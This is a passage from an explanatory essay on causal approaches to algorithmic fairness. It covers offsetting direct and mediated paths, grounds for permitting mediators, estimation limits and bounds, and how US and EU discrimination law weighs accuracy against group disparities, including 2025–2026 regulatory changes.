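The experiments are more informative about the size of the losses. They are consistent with the studies that found little or no trade-off, because those studies often used equalized odds or calibration, as Plečko and Bareinboim point out. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria, but it cannot satisfy a rule that forbids a real effect. The argument also depends on using the recorded outcomes as the target. When accuracy is measured in the imagined FiND world of Leininger and colleagues, a fairness condition can improve a model trained on real data.

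The guarantee covers only the step from the unconstrained optimum to a constrained predictor. It does not cover closing a second path after a first, because that changes an existing requirement instead of adding one. A predictor that closes only the direct path must keep the mediated effect at its real size, while one that closes both paths must set it to zero. Neither requirement is stricter than the other, so the predictor that closes both may have the lower loss.

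This happens when two paths offset each other, as in the earlier pay example, where being a woman lowered pay by 2 directly and raised it by 2 through performance ratings. With random terms of variance 1, as before, subtraction gives these results:

| Paths closed | Error | Women's average minus men's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Direct | 2 | 2 |
| Mediated | 2 | −2 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

Closing either path alone raises the error and opens a gap, so accuracy and fairness, as measured by demographic parity, both get worse. Closing the other path then reverses both changes. The same pattern appears under Plečko and Bareinboim's rule if the predictor is allowed to be nonlinear. The error is 2 after closing the direct path and falls to 1.04 after closing both.

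If the paths only partly offset each other, averaging over the orders in which they are closed can give a path a negative excess loss. Suppose the direct effect is −1 and the mediated effect is +2, which leaves a gap of 1. With subtraction, closing the direct path raises the error by 0.25 if it comes first but lowers it by 0.75 if it comes second, an average of −0.25. The mediated path averages +0.5. Closing the direct path first widens the gap from 1 to 2, while closing the mediated path first lowers it from 1 to −1. The ratio of gap reduction to excess loss is therefore 4 for both paths, so a designer can't use it alone to distinguish the direct path, where both quantities are negative, from the mediated path, where both are positive.

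Closing a second path may increase accuracy without being fair. In the fully offsetting case, a company that closes both paths by subtraction returns to its original model, W − 2A. If the ratings measure performance, the company has recovered its accuracy by restoring the unequal pay it set out to remove.

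## Which mediators may count, and whether their effects can be estimated

Closing a mediated path can correct an injustice or create one, depending on what the mediator measures. The decision to close it involves a moral question about whether the mediator's contribution to the group gap is acceptable and a statistical question about how large that contribution is. Even a precise estimate cannot show that the contribution is acceptable, and people may agree that a path is unfair without being able to estimate its effect.

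### Three grounds for permitting a mediator

Someone might permit a mediator because it is relevant to the task, because people chose it, or because no earlier injustice produced it.

Relevance is easiest to defend in testing. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026) considers an exam question that one group answers correctly more often. If that group has more of the ability the exam is meant to measure, the path through ability is permissible, and only a difference between equally able people makes the question unfair. But a mediator can be relevant to one task and not to another. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion, which made far fewer Black employees eligible. The US Supreme Court found in 1971 that the diploma had little to do with performance in those jobs. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate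 Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses this case and notes that postcodes are also ambiguous, since a postcode can stand in for race or provide legitimate information.

One criterion permits a mediator if it reflects a person's choice, because people are responsible for what they choose. At Berkeley, this would excuse the disparity that arose through applicants' choice of department. But Bickel and his co-authors had already traced those choices to socialisation and education, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, regard the expectation that mathematics is for men as the reason to worry about fairness at all. Other mediators, such as education, depend on both choice and circumstance, because people can decide whether to go to university but not which primary school they attend.

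The third and strictest ground is that education may be a legitimate mediator in one causal account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another, as Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Humility*. If a dataset records years of schooling but not access to good schools, unequal schooling looks like a difference between individuals.

| Mediator | Relevance | Choice | No prior injustice |
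|---|---|---|---|
| Prior arrests, for predicting new arrests | Permits it | Permits only the part due to offending | Forbids it if police arrested one group's offenders more often |
| Education, for hiring | Permits it if the job requires it | Permits later schooling more readily than early schooling | Forbids it if schools were unequal |
| Postcode, for lending | Permits it if it predicts default | Permits it only for people who could have lived elsewhere | Forbids it if segregation decided where people live |

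How much accuracy is lost depends largely on the ground for permitting a mediator. If "relevant" means useful for predicting the recorded outcome, every useful mediator is permissible and there is no excess loss. If any prior injustice rules a mediator out, a court in Broward County might have to block the whole mediated path, which Plečko and Bareinboim estimate would lower AUROC by about 12%. A ground based on individual choice falls between these two but is hard to apply, because an arrest count does not show how much of it reflects offending rather than policing.

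Someone can also accept that the third ground explains what went wrong but hold, like Hedden, that the remedy should often be something other than changing the prediction.

### Whether race or sex can be switched

Direct and mediated effects are defined by comparing what happens to people with what would have happened if their race or sex had been different. Some philosophers and legal scholars think this comparison makes no sense conceptually, whether or not anyone could change a defendant's race before a hearing. Kohler-Hausmann made this argument in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*.

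Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal diagram represents a separate mechanism that could change without changing the others. They compare sex to religion. A diagram might have one arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and another to believing in papal infallibility. Modularity implies that all Catholics could replace Mass with a Saturday Shabbat service and "Catholic" would still mean what it means now. But attending Mass is part of what defines Catholicism, even though an individual Catholic can skip it.

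Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex, such as the association of mathematics with men, are part of what sex is as a social status. If so, an arrow from sex to department in a causal diagram treats part of what sex is as an effect of sex, and the direct and mediated effects at Berkeley are not separate quantities. They propose instead to draw diagrams of what makes up a social group, and to use them to debate which ways of treating its members are wrong.

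Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing theories of race. If race were a biological trait, it could be switched in principle, but they regard that theory as scientifically outdated. Sceptics deny that races exist, and constructivists hold that history and power relations created them, which makes it hard to say what switching an individual's race would involve. Kasirzadeh and Smart also object that the counterfactual is vague. To judge whether a college would have admitted Nora if she had not been Latina, someone has to decide whether the imagined Nora has the same school, neighbourhood and family.

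A common reply is that researchers can vary perceived race instead. In one experiment, researchers sent employers similar résumés with stereotypically Black or white names, and the names affected how many employers called back. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) studies drivers whom police perceived as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. Police were more likely to search or arrest these drivers when they perceived them as Hispanic. Comparing stops of the same driver rules out fixed differences between people as an explanation, but the circumstances of a stop might still affect both how an officer perceives the driver and whether the officer searches the car.

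Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply because people disagree about what a perception of race is. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that researchers can test for discrimination, but only with a theory of what race is and what treatment is fair in light of it.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, identifies a more specific limit for mediated disparities. An employer's perception of a candidate's race can explain the direct path to a hiring decision, but not why the candidate has her present qualifications. Other people's treatment of her over many years may explain her qualifications, but no experiment on the employer varies that treatment. The reply therefore supports estimates of direct effects but leaves estimates of mediated effects open to the objection.

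Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, questions the premise, shared by many on both sides, that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. Suppose a prosecutor charges 50% of people arrested in a heavily policed neighbourhood and 30% of people arrested elsewhere, whatever their race. With location held fixed, race has no effect on charging. If 80% of Black arrestees and 20% of white arrestees come from the heavily policed neighbourhood, the prosecutor charges 46% of Black arrestees and 34% of white arrestees. Letting location vary with race therefore gives an effect of 12 percentage points.

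Leavitt counts both as causal effects, because each compares how the same prosecutor would respond to different files. The choice between them can change a finding. In data from an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning, Leavitt found that Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity, but not when those traits were equal. Because Leavitt's approach does not require race to have caused the arrest location, it cannot separate the mediated part of the 12 points from the spurious part.

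### What an estimate requires

Even if switching the attribute makes sense, estimating a mediated effect requires that no hidden variable affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose each year of education raises income by $2,000, but children of rich parents also stay in school longer and earn more for other reasons. In the data, income might then rise by $3,000 with each year of education. If discrimination deprives one group of two years of schooling, the true mediated effect is $4,000, but the estimate is $6,000. A company that relied on the estimate would overcorrect by $2,000 and underestimate the direct effect by the same amount.

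Estimates can also be wrong because of how people enter a dataset. Suppose police stop 300 of 1,000 Black residents and 100 of 1,000 white residents, and use force in a tenth of the stops in each group. The records of stops show no disparity in the use of force, yet 3% of the Black residents and 1% of the white residents experience it. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020) found in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* that analyses that ignore this kind of selection may severely underestimate disparities in police violence.

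The right sample depends on whose conduct is being studied. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and Basse, 2020) shows that researchers can sometimes estimate discrimination in a later decision, such as a prosecutor's, from records of people already arrested, because the prosecutor first encounters them after the arrest. The recorded facts must account for other relevant differences between the groups. The estimate excludes any earlier discrimination by the police.

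Some counterfactuals remain unknown even with unlimited data. Suppose half of each group scores high on a test. Group membership might affect nobody's score, or it might affect everyone's, so that every high scorer would have scored low in the other group and every low scorer high. The two cases produce identical data, and even an experiment that randomly assigned people to groups would not distinguish them. Yet a model that uses the score is counterfactually fair only in the first case.

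Different group averages narrow the range for how many people would have a different result in the other group, but they don't give an exact share. If 60% of one group and 50% of the other score high, and there is no confounding, the share is between 10% and 90%. Methods that give a single answer also assume something about how each person's score in one group relates to the score they would have in the other, such as that everyone would keep the same rank.

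### When a confounder becomes a mediator

An estimate also depends on the causal diagram. Suppose a lender's most accurate repayment score rises by 2 points for each step on a neighbourhood index, and white applicants live on average one step higher than Black applicants. Nothing else in the score differs between the groups, so the average gap is 2 points. The lender forbids mediated effects but permits spurious ones. If the groups are equal in size and the lender closes a path by subtraction, it must do the following.

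| | Neighbourhood is a confounder | Neighbourhood is a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the 2-point effect | Spurious | Mediated |
| Gap that may remain | 2 points | 0 |
| Excess loss (squared error) | 0 | 1 |

The two columns differ only in whether race affects where people live or is merely associated with it. The applicants, their data and the lender's moral position are the same in both.

Researchers sometimes infer the diagram with causal discovery algorithms, which typically use patterns such as which variables remain correlated once others are held fixed. Nagesh and colleagues ran four of these algorithms on their heart-failure data and compared the results with a diagram they had drawn up with a medical expert. Each algorithm found between 6 and 10 of the 27 links in the expert's diagram and added between 1 and 4 others. In the diagram from Fast Causal Inference (FCI), every mediator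 except ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) became a confounder.

Switching from the expert's diagram to this one changed the estimated direct effect of sex on death from −6.9% to +3.2%, and the mediated effect from −4.5% to +5.0%. These reversals may be noise, since the standard deviations under the expert's diagram were above 39%. The reclassification is more informative, because it would change a designer's obligations even if the estimates were exact. It does not show that the expert was wrong, since an algorithm can easily miss real links in data on 299 patients. However, the benchmark relied on one expert and contained loops that causal diagrams do not normally allow.

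Zanna and colleagues found similar disagreement in a well-known census income dataset. One algorithm drew a direct path from sex to income and several mediated ones. Another drew a direct path from sex but none from race, and FCI could not establish the direction of any complete path from either attribute. Zanna and colleagues recommend reporting such a result as unresolved, since a missing arrow is not evidence that race has no effect. They also want analysts to record which assumptions each conclusion depends on.

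### Bounds instead of a single number

If the data and the diagram do not determine an effect, researchers can calculate the range of values consistent with both, which is called partial identification. Rho and colleagues do this by sampling many models that fit the data and the diagram but have different hidden variables, then computing the effect in each one. Their interval is the middle 95% of the results. In a simulation with 50,000 records, their intervals contained the true direct, mediated and spurious effects.

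They then applied the method to COMPAS, with a score above 5 counting as high. The table gives the intervals in percentage points.

| Attribute | Direct | Mediated | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (African-American or other) | 0 | 0 | 23.5 to 27.7 |
| Age (under or over 30) | 3.3 to 45.1 | −11.1 to −3.5 | −26.1 to 31.6 |
| Sex | 0 | −2.0 to 16.6 | −12.8 to 15.2 |

The direct effect of age is the rise in the chance of a high score if defendants over 30 were under 30 but had the same records. An interval from 3 to 45 percentage points suggests that youth raises the score, but it is too wide to be much help in deciding how much to remove.

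The interval for race is narrow because the diagram, produced by FCI and the researchers' own assumptions, has no causal path from race to the score. The direct and mediated effects are therefore zero, and the spurious effect has to account for the entire gap of 25 points. Plečko and Bareinboim, using data from the same county but a different diagram and comparison, attributed most of the COMPAS gap to direct and mediated effects. If a court permitted only spurious effects, the score would have to change substantially under their diagram, but there would be no forbidden effects to remove under the first. Bounds cover uncertainty within a diagram, and they can all be wrong if the diagram is wrong.

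Rho and colleagues argue that a spurious effect in an algorithm's output can still be unfair, particularly if some of what lies on the path is unknown. The path might, for example, run through a defendant's postcode. So they do not conclude that COMPAS is fair.

### Job-relevant and proxy mediators in résumé screening

Researchers who create their own data avoid some of these problems. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that traits such as sex, education and experience occur together about as often as they do in reality. They used language models, some of which can also read images, to score each résumé from 0 to 100.

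Yu and colleagues classify education and years of experience as job-relevant mediators, whose effects are permissible, and name and address as proxies, whose effects are not. This division follows US employment law, which may excuse disparities that arise from job requirements. The researchers tested race and sex across five occupations, three résumé formats and four models per format, for a total of 120 cases.

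| Pattern of statistically significant effects | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé did not state race or sex | 49 of 80 |
| Both job-relevant and proxy effects | 53 of 120 |
| Job-relevant effect only | 6 of 120 |
| Proxy effect only | 6 of 120 |
| Direct and mediated effects that largely cancelled out | 6 of 120 |

In the 53 cases with both kinds of effect, a single mediated effect would have combined influences the researchers permit with ones they forbid. In the six cases where the effects cancelled, comparing average scores would have made the model look fair. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now well behind the best available, so the counts are weak evidence about current systems.

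The 49 direct effects are puzzling at first, because a model that reads only a résumé can respond to a candidate's sex only through something on the page. Yu and colleagues think the models inferred race and sex from details such as names. The researchers also merged some categories before estimating the effects, so part of a name's influence may appear as a direct effect instead of a proxy effect.

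Yu and colleagues divide the mediators by relevance and set aside the other two grounds. They permit the entire effect of education, even if unequal schools produced the difference, and do not consider whether a particular job needs the degree. They describe the division as a normative choice that others could make differently.

### Justifying a gap by measured risk

Jung and colleagues use risk-adjusted regression to check whether a decision maker treats people with the same risk alike, without estimating any effect of race. They first estimate each person's risk from all the recorded information, including race. They then compare how often people from different groups with equal risk receive the decision. Finally, they test how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

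The method responds to a flaw in the usual practice of controlling for every recorded factor. Suppose a company promotes everyone with a diploma and nobody else. Half of its white workers and a fifth of its Black workers have one, and diplomas are unrelated to performance. Among workers with the same expected performance, the promotion rate is then 30 percentage points higher for white workers than for Black workers. Controlling for education hides this gap, because workers with the same education are promoted at the same rate. Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias.

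They applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The table gives the odds of being frisked relative to white pedestrians.

| Comparison | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.7 | 1.7 |
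| Same on all recorded factors | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Same risk of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Same risk and similar location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for risk increased the disparity because an estimated 2.7% of the white pedestrians were carrying a weapon, compared with 1.5% of the Black and 1.7% of the Hispanic pedestrians. Controlling for all recorded factors hid much of the disparity, because officers often cited behaviour such as "furtive movements", which was correlated with race but only weakly predicted weapons.

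Risk-adjusted regression needs no causal diagram of race, but it does require the decision to have a measurable purpose, such as finding weapons. It also assumes that people the police did not frisk had the same risk as frisked people with the same recorded traits. Officers may notice things they do not record, so Jung and colleagues considered a hidden factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Even with such a factor, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had higher odds of a frisk than white pedestrians of equal risk.

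The result can also depend on how much weight each risk level receives in the average. Among low-risk pedestrians, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but among high-risk pedestrians they frisked Black people more often, so the weights determine which of the two groups the police treated worse overall.

If risk-adjusted regression were applied to courts, errors in arrest records could make part of an unjustified gap look justified. Even with perfect records, the method lets a mediator justify a gap to the extent that it predicts the outcome. If bad schools really have raised a group's risk, the method treats the resulting gap as justified. Someone who objects to prior injustice would still need a causal account of where the risk came from.

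## How much accuracy the law lets a decision maker keep

US courts have mostly used relevance to decide whether to permit a mediator, as the Supreme Court did in the Duke Power case of 1971. That decision introduced disparate impact law, under which a practice that treats everyone alike on paper can be illegal because of its effects. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment discrimination statute.

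### Three steps

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that argues for narrowing the law, sets out who must prove what in an employment case:

1. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and "consistent with business necessity".
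3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that serves the same need with less disparity.

The disparity in the first step is usually a gap in selection rates, so it resembles a violation of demographic parity. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of such a disparity. A gap alone does not decide the case. Accuracy matters in the second step, where an employer can defend a model by showing that it predicts job performance, and in the third, where the employer can object that an alternative predicts less accurately.

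Suppose an employer's screening model is right 80% of the time, and two other models are available.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80% | 20 points |
| The 80% alternative | 80% | 15 points |
| The 79% alternative | 79% | 5 points |

The Office of Legal Counsel holds that an alternative must be "equally effective", taking its cost into account. On this reading, a plaintiff could win with the 80% alternative but not with the 79% one. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Emily Black and colleagues find support in the case law for alternatives that are slightly less effective or somewhat more expensive, so the 79% alternative might also count.

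Under the strict reading, an employer never has to accept an excess loss. This reading helps a plaintiff only when the current model is not on the Pareto frontier. If the current model is the only one with the lowest possible loss, no alternative can match its loss, however large the gap between groups.

The Office of Legal Counsel also makes business necessity easy to show. In its view, a practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose, and courts should presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job. Under the 1978 guidelines, by contrast, employers should validate a selection procedure that has an adverse impact. The difference matters most for weak predictors. If a test is an employer's only information and its correlation with performance is 0.1, dropping it raises the squared error by about 1%. Under the Office's standard,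 the employer could probably keep the test however large a gap it produced between groups.

A plaintiff can also dispute what the model is trained to predict. In the earlier hiring example, the fairer rule looked less accurate only because managers had underrated one group. A plaintiff who could prove that the ratings were wrong could argue that the fairer rule serves the employer's need better.

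### Remedies that may themselves be illegal

The law also forbids disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination or explicit use of a protected characteristic. This ban may rule out the most accurate ways of reducing a gap. The most accurate rule that satisfies demographic parity generally sets a different threshold for each group, but since 1991 Title VII has expressly prohibited employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests because of race or sex.

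Correcting a mediator raises the same problem, because the formula requires each person's group membership. In the earlier linear example, a linear formula that can't use group membership has to drop the mediator to close the whole gap, which gives an error of 4.25 instead of 3.25. A law that forbids the use of group membership can therefore increase the error that results from closing the gap.

Developers can avoid using group membership in individual decisions by training several models that ignore it and then choosing the one with the smallest gap. The Office of Legal Counsel casts doubt on this too, arguing that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case from New Haven, Connecticut. White firefighters had done better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the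 results for fear of a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled against the city because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

*Ricci* is weak support for a ban on comparing models during development. The firefighters had already taken the exam, and the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. The Office's position is also hard to apply. An employer can be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial gap, but under the Office's position it might be discriminating if it adopts that alternative to shrink the gap.

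### A duty to search

Plaintiffs rarely have the data, money or expertise to find an alternative model. Black and colleagues therefore argue that firms should have to search reasonably for one before deploying a model with a disparate impact. Because of model multiplicity, they expect such a search to succeed almost every time. A firm that has not searched has little basis for calling its model "necessary". Developers already compare the accuracy of many versions of a model, so they could compare the gaps between groups at the same time.

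The proposal has some legal history. Soon after the Duke Power decision, a federal appeals court held that an employer had to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court described the search for alternatives as a separate step for the plaintiff, but the 1978 guidelines still made a reasonable search part of the employer's justification.

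Black and colleagues count two models as equally accurate if their accuracy differs by less than a tolerance suited to the context. The choice of tolerance can decide a case. For a lender that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a tolerance of half a percentage point allows up to 500 more mistakes a year. Black and colleagues also accept that an accurate model leaves less room to reduce disparity. If base rates differ by 30 points and a model is 95% accurate in each group, Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that no equally accurate model can have a gap in selection rates below 20 points.

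Evidence from lending suggests that searches for less discriminatory models can succeed. Black and colleagues report that an independent monitor of Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess loans, found models with less disparity and comparable performance without exploring every stage of development. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) report in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that an earlier project reduced racial disparities in loan approvals by 13% without reducing accuracy. That would shrink a 20-point gap to 17.4 points. Most of these researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns and litigates for fair lending.

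### What counts as an alternative

Talia Gillis and colleagues have proposed a formal definition of a less discriminatory alternative. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes their definition as an optimization problem on a fixed dataset, with limits on the false positive rate and the false negative rate. For linear models, Gillis and colleagues solve this problem with mixed-integer programming, a method for problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

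Limiting both error rates is stricter than limiting total error. The three models discussed earlier were each 80% accurate but had group gaps of 30, 10 and 0 points. The models with gaps of 30 and 10 points each make 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, while the model with no gap makes 15 false positives and 25 false negatives. If a lender uses the model with the 30-point gap, and its error rates set the limits, the model with the 10-point gap qualifies as an alternative. The model with no gap does not, because it would refuse five more people who would have repaid.

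Laufer and colleagues object that no definition based only on measured accuracy and disparity can work in court. A lender learns whether people repay only after years, and only for those it approved, so a court has to measure accuracy on the older data used to build the model, though it can measure the gap in approvals on newer applicants. A rule that approves exactly those people in the old data who repaid, and approves every new applicant, would be useless to a lender. Yet if no two applicants are identical, this rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap on the new data.

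A judge would reject that rule, but flexible models can memorize their training data in less obvious ways. Developers normally guard against this by testing a model on data held back from training. In court, no held-back data remain, because the plaintiff can fit an alternative to everything available. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should use a standard of reasonableness to judge how well an alternative is likely to perform in future. A court would, for instance, be more suspicious of an alternative much more complex than the firm's model. Firms can exploit the same weakness by reporting a reduction in disparity that appears only in their training data.

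Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding a model with less disparity and no loss of usefulness is NP-hard in general, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast in every case. But the proof concerns the hardest cases, and they argue that the difficulty is unlikely to be prohibitive in practice. When they generated alternative models at random, some had less disparity on new data, sometimes with no loss of usefulness. Their findings are a good reason not to require a firm to find the least discriminatory model possible, but they don't excuse it from making a reasonable search.

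### Proportionality in the European Union

The corresponding wrong in EU law is indirect discrimination. Under the racial equality directive of 2000, it occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving it are "appropriate and necessary". Similar rules cover other characteristics, such as sex in employment.

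Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant must prove that the practice is justified. An employer with the 80% model would therefore have to explain why it could not use a less harmful one, even if the claimant had not found the 80% alternative. In effect, this puts much of the burden of searching for alternatives on the employer, as Black and colleagues want US law to do.

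European courts can also weigh the harm against the benefit. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, to prevent tampering, but under two metres up elsewhere. The Court held that even if nothing else would prevent tampering, the disadvantage to residents must not be disproportionate to that aim. This test could require an employer to give up one point of accuracy and use the 79% screening model, because the gap would fall by 15 points. The lost accuracy counts in the employer's favour, but the directive doesn't specify how much accuracy an employer must give up to reduce a gap by a given amount, so employers can't easily predict the result.

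Accuracy is a much weaker defence when a firm uses the protected attribute itself. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums based on reliable statistics. Separate thresholds for men and women would face a similar objection, unless they fell within the limited exceptions for positive action.

### US law in late 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), that makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order argues that the threat of lawsuits pushes employers towards racial balancing and away from hiring on merit. It also directs agencies to give enforcement a low priority. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, so its effect varies by area of law.

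The change is greatest for organisations that receive federal funds, such as schools and hospitals. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers them, and agencies banned disparate impact through regulations under it. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact liability from its own regulations in December 2025. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department did the same in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department. Private plaintiffs can't bring these claims in the agencies' place, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that they may not sue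 to enforce these regulations.

For credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concludes in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the credit discrimination statute bans only intentional discrimination, because its text does not mention effects. This abandons a position that federal regulators had held since 1977, relying on congressional reports that pointed to the Duke Power case as a guide. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued to overturn it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and the two sides will be filing arguments until January 2027.

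Mortgage lenders are still subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 allows disparate impact claims. In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its disparate impact regulations and leaving the courts to interpret the Act.

In employment, the three-step test remains in the statute, but the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion advises the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to read it narrowly. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* quotes employment lawyer Christopher Patrick, who points out that the opinion does not change the law and that private plaintiffs can still sue. The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the government's schedule projected a final rule in November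 2026, effective January 2027.

State laws are a further check, and the CFPB acknowledges that its rule leaves them unchanged (KPMG, 2026). American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules. The executive order directs the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides such state rules.

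Massachusetts has already applied such rules to a predictive model. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects. This rate is a mediator that may well help predict repayment. To defend its use under a disparate impact test, a lender would have to show how much worse its predictions would be without it.
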